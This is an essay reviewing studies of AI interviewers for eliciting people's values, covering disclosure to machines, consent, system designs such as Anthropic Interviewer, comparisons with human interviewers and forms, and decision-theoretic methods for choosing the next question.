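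Most questions about values are probably only mildly sensitive. Few people find it traumatic to discuss whether they put their career before their family, but nearly everyone knows which answer sounds better. If a warm interviewer says "That's lovely" when a woman mentions her daughter, the woman learns which answers earn approval. Attentiveness and coordination therefore seem safer to cultivate than positivity, because an interviewer can show that she is following closely without showing that she is pleased.

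### Whether people tell a machine more

Long before language models existed, researchers studied whether people open up to computers. Oates, Crichton and colleagues (2022), in *Audio, video, chat, email, or survey*, describe a 1996 experiment by Roger Tourangeau and Tom Smith that asked people about their sexual behaviour. People disclosed more when they answered on a computer themselves than when an interviewer asked the questions aloud and typed in the answers. Both methods involved a computer, so Tourangeau and Smith concluded that the interviewer's presence made the difference.

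In 2014 Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues had people talk to an animated interviewer on a screen. They told some participants that a computer was running it and others that a person was controlling it remotely. Those who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosing personal information and made less effort to manage the impression they gave. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

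This experiment is the best-known evidence that a machine may have an advantage as an interviewer because it is not a person. The on-screen character behaved like an attentive listener for both groups, so people could have its attention without feeling judged. However, the researchers recorded everyone, and the groups differed in whether they thought someone was watching live. People may care just as much about who sees the recording later. The 2014 system also relied on prepared questions and responses, whereas today's AI interviewers write their own follow-ups and can sound much more like a person with opinions.

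### The British employment survey

A British survey shows how much an interviewer might affect people's answers. The Skills and Employment Survey has asked people about their working lives since 1986, traditionally face to face, and in 2024 the researchers also ran an online version. *Qui pose la question ?* (Guillaud, 2026) reports the job satisfaction results, drawing on a column by Sarah O'Connor in the *Financial Times*. Face to face, 14% of people said they were dissatisfied with their jobs, down from 17% in 2012, which on its own would suggest that British workers had become a little happier. Online, 23% said they were dissatisfied.

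In *Skills and Employment Survey 2024*, Butt, Jessop and colleagues (2025) compared the interviewer and online versions question by question. Interviewers spoke to 2,824 people, and 1,892 completed the online version. Before the survey began, the researchers identified 167 questions on which they expected people to give rosier answers to an interviewer. The online answers were less positive or less socially desirable on 81% of these questions. The difference was statistically significant for 63% and significant in the opposite direction for 10%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the pattern.

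A difference between the online and face-to-face respondents is harder to rule out. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to a version. The online respondents belonged to a panel that regularly answers surveys, and only about 5% of those eligible for the original recruitment took part, compared with 32% for the face-to-face survey. Butt and colleagues adjusted for age, education, occupation and a dozen other characteristics, and most of the differences remained. They could not adjust for temperament or for habits people pick up from answering many surveys.

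An interviewer may influence people's answers without asking anything. In the face-to-face survey, 83% of respondents filled in two sections on a computer by themselves while the interviewer sat nearby. Of the questions in those sections that the researchers considered vulnerable to the method of asking, 79% still showed a notable difference from the online version. Butt and colleagues think the interviewer's presence may have caused this. The other explanation they consider is that the minority who answered these sections aloud gave very different answers.

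Berzelak and Vehovar, in *Mode effects on socially desirable responding in web surveys*, analysed 89 items from a pilot of an international survey on families. They also found that online answers were less prone to social desirability bias than answers given face to face or by telephone.

None of this is direct evidence about AI interviewers, because they reply and online forms don't. People should answer an AI interviewer more frankly if they treat it as a form that asks good follow-up questions, but they may give more polite answers if they treat it as a person.

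### From short answers to less judgement

People disclosed little in early trials with AI interviewers. *Can AI drive innovation in qualitative research?*, by three researchers at the British innovation foundation Nesta, describes almost 200 interviews that chatbots conducted within a few weeks. Many answers were only a few words long, and the chatbots often failed to follow up. The researchers judged that one interview by a person could yield as much as dozens by a chatbot. The difference may be partly due to length, since the chatbot interviews lasted about 15 minutes and interviews by people last 30 to 60.

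Some participants treated the conversation as an exam and looked up answers with a search engine or ChatGPT. Someone who asks a chatbot why people skip the gym and pastes in the reply has told the interviewer nothing about herself. A person sitting across the table would have discouraged this just by being there. But other participants said they felt less pressured and less judged than in an ordinary interview.

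Nesta's *Testing AI-powered interviewers with vulnerable groups* describes a later prototype for a more sensitive use, interviewing parents of young children in London. It started with easy questions, such as the children's ages, and worked up to stress and difficult births. Five parents looked at it in 45-minute sessions and generally saw it as a safe and non-judgemental place to share personal experiences. They didn't share any, because Nesta asked only how they would feel about answering. People are not very good at predicting such things, and Nesta had recruited parents who were eager to help, so these results do little more than justify a proper trial.

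According to Guillaud, Mallory Durran of Nesta has since seen both reactions. People who distrust AI still gave short or blunt answers. Others found it easier to talk about their experiences when they didn't have to look someone in the eye, and people who could use their own language instead of English said far more than they did in person. The language might matter more than the interviewer in that last case, since a human interviewer who spoke it might have had the same success.

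People can be fairly willing to start talking to an AI about personal matters. In a pilot described in OpenResearch's *Can AI Help Surveys Keep Up with How People Work Today?* (2026), about 79% of respondents agreed to chat with an AI about stress. Many who began with a single word ended up describing how money, health, work and caring for relatives affected one another. They were already taking part in OpenResearch's study of unconditional cash payments, so they had some reason to trust the organisation. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), which draws on interviews about AI at work, cautions that bots may make it easier for people to begin disclosing things but limit how deep they go. In one session, the bot ended the conversation while the participant was still engaged.

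### What a machine still needs

An AI interviewer can produce most of the behaviour that people associate with rapport. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents who knew that they were talking to an AI rated it as polite, motivating, clear and impartial, and found the conversation relaxed and pleasant. They rated it lower for compassion, though still above the middle of the scale, which is a low bar. These interviews would probably still count as having good rapport by the respondent's half of Horsfall's measure. The interviewer's half doesn't apply, because an AI's answer about whether it found the conversation pleasant wouldn't be useful.

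But people may not speak up when something is wrong. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) examined the transcripts that participants had rated least comfortable. Real people often didn't tell the AI interviewer they were uncomfortable, then reported the offending questions in a survey afterwards. Without a cue to move on, the interviewer kept probing subjects such as discrimination. It did move on when simulated participants, played by a language model, said things like "I don't really want to get into it".

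Some people therefore seem to stay polite even when they aren't talking to a person. This also means that a designer who tests an interviewer only on simulated respondents will overestimate how considerate it is. A human interviewer might notice a change of tone or a glance at the door. A text-based AI interviewer could instead ask now and then whether the person wants to change the subject, and offer a button that lets her skip a question without explaining why.

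The evidence suggests that attentiveness and coordination matter about as much for a machine interviewer as for a human one. People told Nesta's early chatbots very little when the chatbots failed to follow up. Warmth seems less necessary, and too much of it could bring back people's wish to please the interviewer. No study described here varied the three components separately, so a designer would have to test this.

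### Who will read the answers

Suppose the woman talks to three AI interviewers that ask identical questions in an identical tone. One is run by a university, one by her health insurer and one by her employer. She might tell the university's interviewer that she hasn't exercised since March, and tell the insurer's that she walks to work every day, which is also true. She might not mention her daughter at all to her employer's. What she discloses depends mainly on what could happen to her once somebody reads the transcript, and little on how pleasant the interviewer is.

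This problem is most obvious at work. In a September 2026 study of employees at a consulting firm, employees gave a favourable rating and later voiced a serious concern in between 20 and 41% of sessions. The rating is the easiest part of a session to pass on to a manager, so employees have a reason to keep it favourable whatever else they say. But some may have meant both, since a person can approve of a project and still think part of it is going badly wrong. Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling some employees that only outsiders would see their answers, and others that their managers would.

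People also treat conversations differently from finished work. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (2026), researchers asked knowledge workers what material they would let colleagues or AI systems reuse. Conversations were what participants most often said they wouldn't release. One said that conversations were "more unpredictable and less controlled" than other material, another said that people could take them out of context, and a third thought a discussion of an employee's annual review was too personal. Only six people in the human group and five in the AI group withheld conversations, but the similar numbers suggest that people worry about the content whoever receives it.

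Anonymity has less effect on disclosure than one might expect. Oates and colleagues first ran a small study of people who buy sensitive items online, such as illegal drugs or sex aids. They chose a secure chat system so that participants could stay anonymous, but many gave their names or personal email addresses anyway. In the main study, they randomly assigned 154 interviews to seven conditions, including a chat designed to make people feel identifiable. They found little evidence that the type of interview changed what people said, but with about 22 interviews per condition, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

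A conversation about values is also hard to make anonymous, because the concrete episodes that make it informative also identify the speaker. Even with the woman's name removed, her sister would recognise her at once from her father's stroke at sixty, her walk to work and the evening in the car park. A questionnaire that records "health: very important" doesn't have this problem.

### Consent and confidentiality in an AI interview

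People often read what respondents tell a machine interviewer, though respondents may assume that nobody will. Nesta, for example, plans to scan parents' messages for signs of danger, such as mentions of self-harm or domestic violence, and to have a person immediately review any that are flagged. This is a sensible precaution, since a parent in trouble might otherwise confide in software that can't help her. But it also makes a stranger most likely to read the most private things people say. If people share these things because they believe nobody will read them, the interviewer is relying on a misunderstanding to get candid answers.

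Other readers of a participant's answers are less visible to her. In one project, Nesta used a chatbot on WhatsApp to conduct 200 interviews, then analysed 120 transcripts by hand and the other 80 with NotebookLM, an AI tool from Google. A participant might reasonably want to know that several companies' systems could handle her answers, and whether any of those companies may keep the answers or train a model on them.

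Consent therefore has to cover more than a willingness to answer questions. Before the interview starts, the woman needs to know:

- who is asking, and what decisions the record will affect
- whether she is talking to an AI, and when a person will read what she says
- which companies store or process the transcript, for how long, and whether they can train models on it
- how to skip a question, stop, or withdraw her answers afterwards

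Oates and colleagues told participants at the start that they could skip any question and withdraw during or after the interview. A withdrawal is simple to honour while the answers are only stored in a file, but much harder once a developer has trained a model on them, so a promise of withdrawal needs a cutoff date.

Nesta adds that people need to know what the AI cannot do. Its team listed more than 50 possible consequences of interviewing parents this way. One of the most serious was that a parent might mistake the interviewer for a support service and expect someone to act on what she said. A sympathetic manner makes this mistake more likely, which is another reason to limit the interviewer's warmth.

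Strict confidentiality makes results harder to check. *Can AI interview?* (2026) compared chat interviews led by AI with ones led by people. Participants were promised that their words would not be shared, so the published materials include the interview guide, the AI's instructions and the scores that two coders gave each answer, but not the answers. Outsiders can repeat the statistics and see how often the coders agreed, but they can't judge whether an answer deserved its score or whether the interviewer suggested answers to participants.

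## How AI interviewers work and how they compare with people

An AI interviewer is a language model given written instructions and connected to the respondent through an ordinary chat or voice program. Researchers have mostly used general-purpose models without training them further for interviewing, so their design work goes into writing the instructions and deciding how much of the interview to leave to the model.

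### From a research goal to a finished interview

Geiecke and Jaravel (2025), in *Conversations at Scale*, published the complete instructions for their interviewer, so it is possible to follow one system from start to finish. It runs on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI. Suppose a researcher wants to use it to find out what people value about their free evenings. She writes instructions in four parts:

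1. The role. The model is to act as a professor who specialises in qualitative interviews, and she states what it should find out.
2. The outline. She fixes the opening question word for word, so that everyone starts in the same way, and allows up to about 30 questions on the main topic.
3. The general instructions, which stay the same for every topic. The model should let the respondent bring up subjects, ask for concrete events, find out where her views come from, welcome different opinions, keep to the topic and ask one question per message. It should never suggest an answer, "not even a broad theme".
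4. The codes. The model sends "x7y8" and nothing else when the interview is over, and "5j3k" if the respondent writes something legally or ethically problematic.

The general instructions condense Small and Calarco's criteria for good interviews, including palpable evidence and cognitive empathy.

The woman with the neglected gym membership opens the page and reads the first question. She types that she mostly stays at home but keeps meaning to go to the gym. The program sends the model the instructions and the whole conversation so far, and the model writes the next message, perhaps a question about the last time she meant to go. Each time she replies, the program adds her reply to the conversation and sends everything again, until the interview ends.

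The model either writes a follow-up or starts a new subject, with no separate step for making that choice and no visible reason for it. The instructions give some guidance. For example, if the respondent can't answer, the model should try the question from a different angle before moving on, as the human interviewer did in the wine-cooler conversation.

When the topic seems exhausted, the model asks whether the woman wants to discuss anything else. If she doesn't, it asks her to rate from 1 to 4 how well the interview describes her views. After any remaining parts of the outline, it sends the code "x7y8". The program shows a prewritten goodbye in place of the code and closes the chat. For interviews about what makes life meaningful, Geiecke and Jaravel added another code for answers that might indicate depression, which ended the chat with a message that linked to mental health services.

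A researcher can adapt this design to a new subject by rewriting little more than the outline. Geiecke and Jaravel tried it on subjects including housing, climate change and trust in government, and interviewed 422 French voters a week before the 2024 legislative election. But nothing enforces most of the instructions, and the models of the time had trouble consistently following even the simple rule of asking one question per message.

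### Dividing the work among several models

In *Can AI interview?*, researchers in Copenhagen left much less to the model. They wrote all the main questions and set a maximum number of follow-ups for each. In interviews with students about getting help with their studies, "How did you get help?" allowed up to five follow-ups, and "Who else did you consider asking?" allowed up to two. Three "agents", all the same language model with different instructions, handle the remaining tasks.

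| Agent | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Makes yes-or-no decisions about what comes next | Skips a main question that the student has already answered |
| Rephraser | Fits the next main question to earlier answers | Mentions the statistics course the student has just described |
| Prober | Writes follow-up questions | Asks how the student chose whom to approach |

This arrangement ensures that students discuss much the same topics, and it lets researchers justify every main question in advance, for example to an ethics committee. It is also less likely to reveal values the researchers didn't expect. In Geiecke and Jaravel's interviews about meaning in life, about 17% of people named the care and company of pets as a major source of meaning, as many as named religion. A researcher writing a list of main questions might not have thought of pets. The freer design therefore seems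 better for identifying values, and the stricter one for comparing people on values the researcher already knows about.

Dividing the work among several agents can slow the conversation. Geiecke and Jaravel cite an earlier system of this kind, by Felix Chopra and Ingar Haaland, in which respondents typically waited six seconds for a question. Geiecke and Jaravel's own interviewer starts to reply almost at once. But the Copenhagen system took only about three seconds on average, and a short wait may even help. One of Geiecke and Jaravel's respondents complained that the AI was "too fast" and that the interview felt like an interrogation.

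The two designs also call for different models. Geiecke and Jaravel recommend the most capable ones, because a single model has to follow a long list of instructions. The Copenhagen researchers used OpenHermes 2.5, which has about 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). It is small enough to run on a research group's own computer, so confidential answers don't have to go to an outside company, and no company can change the model halfway through a study. In internal tests, the team found that another 7-billion-parameter model, whose training data are public, did not interview well enough.

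### Anthropic Interviewer

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the largest study yet conducted by an AI interviewer. Anthropic (2025) introduced Anthropic Interviewer, a tool that works in three stages: planning, interviewing and analysis. Researchers first set the study's goals, and Claude drafts an interview guide for them to edit. Claude then interviews each participant for 10 to 15 minutes, adapting its follow-up questions to the answers. Finally, Claude compares the transcripts with the original plan, picks out themes and quotations, and works with researchers to interpret them. Anthropic says the interviews take place in the participant's own language.

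Anthropic first tested the tool by interviewing 1,250 professionals about using AI at work: 1,000 from a wide range of occupations, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. It recruited them through crowdworker platforms, where people take on small online tasks, rather than from among its own users. Afterwards, 97.6% rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7, and 97% did the same for how well the conversation had captured their thoughts.

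These ratings are encouraging, but every participant had the same interviewer, so there are no ratings of other interviewers to compare them with. Choice blindness may also have raised the second figure. The transcripts are more useful than the ratings because Anthropic published all of them, with the participants' consent, and anyone can check how Claude asked its questions.

In the second, far bigger study, Anthropic invited Claude users to an interview over one week in December 2025, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the interviewer asked everyone a set list of questions, including "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" and how AI might develop in ways contrary to what the person valued. Claude then sorted each person's answers into one main hope and any number of concerns. The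 most common hope was to do better work (18.8%), and the most common concern was that AI is unreliable (26.7%).

Many people started by talking about productivity. When the interviewer asked what greater productivity would make possible, some gave quite different answers. For example, people who had said they wanted to automate their email turned out to want more time with their families. This follow-up question is one step of laddering. A questionnaire would probably have recorded only the wish for productivity. As in any laddering interview, though, some people may have made up the deeper reason when asked for it. Claude also chose which of each person's hopes to count as the main one, so the percentages partly depend on those choices.

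A company that interviews its own users about its own kind of product faces further problems. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample largely misses people who tried Claude and gave up on it. The interview asked about hopes before concerns, which may have led people to dwell on the positive. Anthropic also excluded people who never answered the question about concerns from its analysis of concerns. Claude was both the interviewer and the product being discussed. One user, who had lost a friend after confiding in Claude instead, described the mistake as talking to "you". Some people may find it awkward to criticise an AI system while talking to it, though plenty of participants did.

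Claude conducted the interviews, classified the answers and pulled out the quotations, so the same misunderstanding could recur at every stage. Averaging over 80,508 interviews can't remove that kind of error. Anthropic also has a stake in the results because it uses them to develop Claude and inform policymakers. For newer studies, Anthropic may combine people's answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude, which could show where what people say doesn't match what they do.

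### Tests against human interviewers

The Copenhagen experiment was a small but direct test. The researchers randomly assigned university students to an AI or a human interviewer and analysed 41 interviews. Participants typed in one room, while the two human interviewers, who had some training in interviewing but were not experts, typed in the room next door. The AI and the humans used the same chat program, guide and instructions, and participants knew which kind of interviewer they had.

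| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews analysed | 20 | 21 |
| Median length | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Average time to produce a question | 3 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Average number of questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Average text from the participant | 3,244 characters | 1,968 characters |
| Average length of an answer | 112 characters | 150 characters |
| Average specificity, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
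| Average relevance, from 1 to 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Participants who skipped a question | 5 | 0 |

The AI interviewer asked more than twice as many questions as the human interviewers in about the same time, mainly because it didn't need the 39 seconds they took to read an answer and type a reply. Participants therefore wrote 65% more in total, although their individual answers tended to be shorter. The difference in answer length could be due to chance. The number of questions also depended on the limit of 44 that the researchers set in the guide, which seven of the 20 AI interviews reached. A lower limit would have produced fewer questions and less text.

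Specificity matters more for an interview about values. Two coders scored a sample of the answers, and the average difference between the groups was small. But with so few interviews, the data are compatible with anything from a human advantage of 0.71 points to an AI advantage of 0.36. The estimate also depends on the first day, when the researchers discarded four faulty AI interviews but kept the four human ones, which were less specific than later ones. Without that day, the human advantage could be as large as 0.94 points, nearly a quarter of the scale. The researchers therefore found no clear difference in specificity, but they had too few interviews to show that the AI interviewer got equally specific answers.

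Five participants used the skip button 22 times, all in AI interviews. The researchers suggest that people may find it less embarrassing to refuse a machine, that they may have treated the AI interview more like a survey, or that the many follow-ups became repetitive. If people skipped because it was less embarrassing, the skips are partly an advantage of AI interviews, because a person who feels unable to skip a question about her values may invent an answer, which is worse for the record than a missing one.

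Geiecke and Jaravel used better-qualified human interviewers, four doctoral students or recent PhDs from the London School of Economics and Oxford. These interviewers conducted some interviews face to face and others by text chat, while the AI used text or voice. Eight sociology doctoral students then graded transcripts without being told which kind of interview each came from. They gave each transcript two grades, one relative to what a human expert could have achieved by text chat and one relative to what an expert could have achieved face to face. On both scales, 3 stood for an average expert and 5 for the best.

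| Interviewer | Grade relative to an expert using text chat | Grade relative to an expert face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Human, text chat | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| AI, text chat | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| AI, voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |

Each average comes from only 15 to 17 grades and has a standard error of about 0.3, so a half-point gap between two rows could easily be chance. The clearest difference is between the two rows for human interviewers, whose average grade fell from 3.6 to 2.3, on the face-to-face scale, when they had to type. A comparison by text chat, like the one in Copenhagen, therefore tests people in their weaker medium. The Copenhagen researchers also expect human interviewers to do better in person, where they can build rapport.

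In an earlier exercise, sociologists graded 20 of the AI's text interviews against what a human expert could have achieved interviewing by text. Their 40 grades averaged 2.95, almost exactly the grade for an average expert. No interview received a 5.

### Whether experts still get richer answers

*AI Conversational Interviewing* cites Cuevas and colleagues for its claim that AI interviewers collect less rich data than expert interviewers, but that study had no human interviewers. It compared two chatbots that used language models with one that asked fixed questions. Answers rarely contained specific motives or personal examples, so the chatbots fell short of a high standard, but an expert might also have fallen short with the same people in the same short conversation.

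Geiecke and Jaravel's grades come closer to testing the claim. On the face-to-face scale, human interviewers working in person scored 0.8 points above the text-based AI, about twice the standard error of the difference. They scored only 0.2 points above the voice AI, well within the margin of error. In text chat, the AI's average score was slightly higher than the humans'. However, the graders assessed the interviewer's performance, which is related to the richness of the answers but not the same as it. They also read transcripts, so they could not hear tone of voice.

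A skilled person face to face therefore probably still gets more out of an interview than an AI that types, but it is unclear whether this also holds for an AI that speaks. All of these interviews lasted only about half an hour. None of the studies compared an AI with an expert who talks to the same person four times for three hours, where experience and trust would probably matter most.

### Tests against forms and fixed questions

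Few people would ever be interviewed by an expert, so for most the realistic alternative to an AI interviewer is a form. Geiecke and Jaravel recruited 466 Americans and randomly assigned them to an AI interview about what makes life meaningful or to open text boxes on the same questions. People wrote an average of 460 words in the interview and 190 in the text boxes. Two doctoral students in sociology then compared 20 pairs of responses. Each pair matched an interview with a set of text-box answers that ranked about as high for length among the text-box responses as the interview did among the interviews. The students found the interview more informative in 30 of their 40 judgements and the text boxes more informative in one.

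After the interview, 52% of people said they could clearly pinpoint the sources of meaning in their lives, compared with 41% of those who had filled in the boxes. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the interview probably caused the difference. But the figures can't show whether it helped people put into words something they already cared about or led them to form a neat answer on the spot.

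Cuevas and colleagues compared generated follow-up questions with fixed ones. Their participants answered questions about the values that AI systems should have. The more advanced chatbots had one module that wrote follow-ups to suit the answers and another that summarised the conversation for the participant to confirm or correct. According to Geiecke and Jaravel, people were more satisfied with the language-model interviewer, but their answers were no richer than when every follow-up was the same.

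The two studies may disagree because one compared the AI with text boxes, which have no follow-up questions, and the other with a fixed chatbot that did ask for more. Much of the benefit may come from asking any follow-up at all, and less from how well it fits the answer. If so, a designer with a limited budget could get much of the benefit from a few standard probes, such as "Can you give me an example?" The studies also used early models, and a better model might write follow-ups that make more of a difference.

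*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) reports a web survey experiment with 1,800 participants from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. During the survey, chatbots asked people to elaborate on their answers and sorted the answers into categories. The answers became more detailed and informative, but people enjoyed the survey slightly less. The chatbots sorted the answers moderately well, but they assigned somewhat too many categories because respondents tended to agree with whatever the chatbot proposed.

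People's reluctance was more obvious in Germany, where *AI Conversational Interviewing* had an AI interview people about migration for around ten minutes, then gave them an ordinary questionnaire on the same subject. Respondents rated the interview as more motivating, and a large majority said it captured their views much better. Yet many said they would prefer the questionnaire next time, especially those who had typed their answers. Typing takes effort, and typed answers grew steadily shorter after about the tenth exchange.

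These ratings probably make the method look more popular than it is, because many people quit before giving one. The researchers assigned 1,039 people to an interview but could analyse only 571, or 55%. They lost about a quarter because respondents had to copy an identification number by hand, and some interviews could not be matched to survey records. Others dropped out or stopped after a few answers, most often when told to answer by speaking. The matching problem is easy to fix, but dropout is more serious for anyone studying what a whole population values, since those who stay may differ from those who leave.

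The remaining interviews did show a difference between party supporters that the questionnaire missed. On an 11-point scale about restricting immigration, supporters of two centrist parties, the SPD and the FDP, gave fairly similar answers, averaging 5.2 and about 6.5. In conversation, SPD supporters devoted 19% of what they said to social cohesion, compared with 9% for FDP supporters. Two people can support much the same policy for different reasons, and an interviewer needs to know those reasons to predict how they would judge a new proposal.

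### Speaking or typing

The German researchers assigned some people to speak and some to type, and let others choose between the two. Respondents typically spoke 556 words in a voice interview and wrote 222 in a typed one. They used shorter and simpler sentences when speaking than when typing. Those who spoke also had more trouble with the technology. Only 56% of them reported no difficulty in giving answers, compared with 79% of those who typed. Of the 346 people given a choice, 249 chose to type, but those who chose to speak strongly preferred the AI interview to the questionnaire.

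*Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews* (Valli, 2026) found a similar pattern in 252 interviews. People who spoke used 236% more words than those who typed, but their answers contained only 28% more themes. Most of the extra words must therefore have gone into themes that a typed answer would also have included. Those words may still have added depth, such as an example or a reason, but word counts greatly exaggerate the advantage of speech. Participants felt about equally willing to open up whether they spoke or typed, and 55% would rather type, for comfort and privacy.

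A spoken interview can also preserve hesitations. The German team lost much of this information by storing transcripts without audio, though this protects people's privacy. Most respondents would like to choose whether to speak or type, but giving them the choice makes them harder to compare. Those who speak will seem to have more to say about their values than those who type, even if they care no more about them.

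### Failures and changes of model

On the first day of the Copenhagen experiment, the AI interviewer repeated questions, and in one interview it produced long passages that had nothing to do with the subject. The researchers threw out all four of that day's AI interviews and revised the system. Their results therefore describe an interviewer that had already failed once and been repaired. Repetition also bothered some of Geiecke and Jaravel's respondents, 19% of whom said they would rather talk to a human next time, compared with 43% who would choose an AI. (The rest didn't mind.)

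Voice systems must also judge from a silence whether the person has finished. In a pre-test of the German study, some people complained that the interviewer interrupted them while they were still thinking. This is a serious fault in an interview about values, because people may do their most productive thinking in the pause before a second answer. The researchers changed the timing, and most people in the main study found it reasonable, though some still complained that replies came too soon or too late. Fewer than 1% of respondents reported offensive or inappropriate behaviour from the interviewer.

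Shortly before the German study began, OpenAI released GPT-5, and the researchers tried their instructions on it. It drifted off the subject and asked so many follow-up questions that the interviews became far too long. The researchers went back to GPT-4o, which had worked well with the same instructions. If the model had changed halfway through data collection, people interviewed later might have appeared to hold more complicated views about migration simply because the interviewer had asked them more questions.

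Anyone who changes the model should therefore test the whole interviewer again. The German team's procedure would be a reasonable start. Before the study, team members posed as respondents who talked nonsense or tried to sabotage the conversation, checked the interviewer's behaviour against a list of possible faults, and revised its instructions.

Most of these tests used models much weaker than those of late 2026. Geiecke and Jaravel's main interviews and the German text interviews ran on 2024 versions of GPT-4o, and the Copenhagen model was small even for its time. Newer models may well keep to one question per message and repeat themselves less, so the results probably understate what a carefully designed AI interviewer can now do. But the GPT-5 episode shows that a newer model can interview worse when given instructions written for an older one. None of these experiments has compared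 a late-2026 model with human interviewers, so the size of any improvement is also unknown.

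## Choosing the next question and knowing when to stop

A language model that interviews people from written instructions has no explicit way to compare the questions it could ask next. A laddering interviewer has a rule, which is to ask why the last answer matters, but she can't tell from the rule whether a different question would be more useful or whether asking anything more is worth the respondent's time. Decision theory offers a way to work out both if someone can list what the respondent might want and how he might answer.

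### The arithmetic of a question

Suppose a program has to recommend one activity to the woman with the neglected gym membership, and it allows for only two types of person. Type 1 likes to exercise with family and type 2 likes to exercise alone. Before the conversation, the program treats the two types as equally likely. (Statisticians call these starting probabilities the prior.) It can recommend a family swimming pass, which is worth 10 to type 1 and nothing to type 2, or a walking plan, which is worth 6 to both. It has two questions available:

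- Question A: "Would you rather exercise with your family than by yourself?" Of type 1, 90% say yes, and of type 2, 10%.
- Question B: "Did you play team sports at school?" Of type 1, 60% say yes, and of type 2, 40%.

After each answer the program updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. With *z* for the type and *a* for the answer, the rule is

P(z | a) = P(a | z) P(z) / P(a).

Half of all people say yes to question A, so a yes raises the probability of type 1 from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.9. A yes to question B raises it only to 0.6.

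One way to compare the questions is by how much uncertainty they remove. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H(z) = −Σ P(z) log₂ P(z), which is 1 bit when two types are equally likely and 0 when the program is certain. The information gain of a question *q* is the expected fall in entropy:

IG(q) = H(z) − Σₐ P(a) H(z | a)

Question A leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty whichever answer the woman gives, so it gains 0.53 bits. Question B leaves 0.97 bits and gains 0.03.

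Another way is to ask how much better the recommendation will be. If U(x) is what option *x* is worth to her, the value of information is the expected worth of the best option after the answer, minus the expected worth of the best option now:

VoI(q) = Σₐ P(a) maxₓ E[U(x) | a] − maxₓ E[U(x)]

| | No question | After question A | After question B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of type 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 if yes, 0.1 if no | 0.6 if yes, 0.4 if no |
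| Expected worth of the swimming pass | 5 | 9 if yes, 1 if no | 6 if yes, 4 if no |
| Expected worth of the walking plan | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Average worth of the best option | 6 | 7.5 | 6 |

Question A is therefore worth 1.5. Question B is worth nothing, because no answer to it would make the swimming pass the better choice. If we subtract 1 for the time and patience each question takes from the woman, the program should ask A and then stop, because after A even a question that revealed her type for certain would be worth at most 0.6.

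Information gain and value of information can differ. If the walking plan were worth 9.5 to everyone, question A would still gain 0.53 bits, but the program would recommend walking whatever the answer, so the question's value of information would be zero. Calculating value of information therefore requires knowing which decision the answers will inform. An interviewer who records someone's values before anyone has chosen how to use them has to rely on information gain or a similar measure.

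Judging questions one at a time can also make a program stop too early. Suppose it has two questions like B, and the answers are independent for people of the same type. Two yeses would raise the probability of type 1 to 0.69, which makes the swimming pass worth 6.9. The program gets two yeses 26% of the time, so the pair is worth 0.24, although the first question alone is worth nothing. If asking each question subtracts 0.1 from the value, the program should ask both, but it can only calculate this by looking two questions ahead. Few systems look that far ahead, because the number of possible question sequences grows very quickly.

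The calculation is easy compared with finding its inputs. Someone has to supply the types, the probability of each answer, and the value of each option.

### Letting a language model write the questions

A designer can avoid supplying any of this by letting a language model choose the questions. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call this approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. Their stated aim is to balance how well a model predicts a person's judgements against the effort that person has to make. They told GPT-4 to ask something informative and easy to answer, without calculating this balance for each question. They later gave it the transcript and had it predict the person's judgements.

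In a test of GATE, 388 people each had five minutes to convey what they wanted. The three tasks were to predict which of 16 articles a person would like to read, in which of 28 situations they would find it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which of 54 email addresses they would consider valid. GPT-4 asked one group open questions, asked another yes-or-no questions, and gave a third invented examples to judge. For comparison, other people wrote a paragraph about their preferences, and in the article task some labelled existing articles.

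Open questions led to better predictions than these alternatives for articles and email addresses. In the loaf-of-bread task, the closest to a question about values, open questions did about as well as a written paragraph. The researchers had only 20 to 30 people for each method in each task, so they could have missed a moderate advantage. In early trials they also let people talk freely with the model, but it repeated itself or followed the latest answer and lost track of the task, so they kept to fixed types of question.

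The best type of question may change during a conversation. In a user study in *When and How to Ask* (2026), participants compared questions about attributes with questions about particular items at different stages of a dialogue with a recommendation system. They mostly chose the questions about attributes early on, but their choices shifted as the dialogue went on.

A model that asks questions badly can do worse than one that asks none. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 language models on ten sets of problems, ranging from mathematics to social situations. Each problem came from a simulated user who wanted a certain kind of explanation, such as one with little jargon or plenty of reassurance. The user answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and the model could take up to five turns. The researchers scored the model's explanation on a scale where 0 meant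 it was as good as a generic answer and 100 meant it was as good as one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences.

In 61 of the 210 combinations of a model and a problem set, or 29%, the average score was below zero. The paper's abstract presents this as the share of attempts that did worse than a generic answer, but each combination's score is an average over many conversations, so the share of individual conversations that went wrong could be higher or lower. The models asked only about one and a half questions on average, and after one or two answers they often seem to have changed parts of the explanation that had been fine. Models that asked more questions tended to do better, but when the researchers forced models to ask two, four or eight, results improved on social problems and got worse on mathematical ones.

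The models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may ask more questions. The test also covered how people like things explained, which is easier to ask about than what they care about in life.

### Learning from other people's answers

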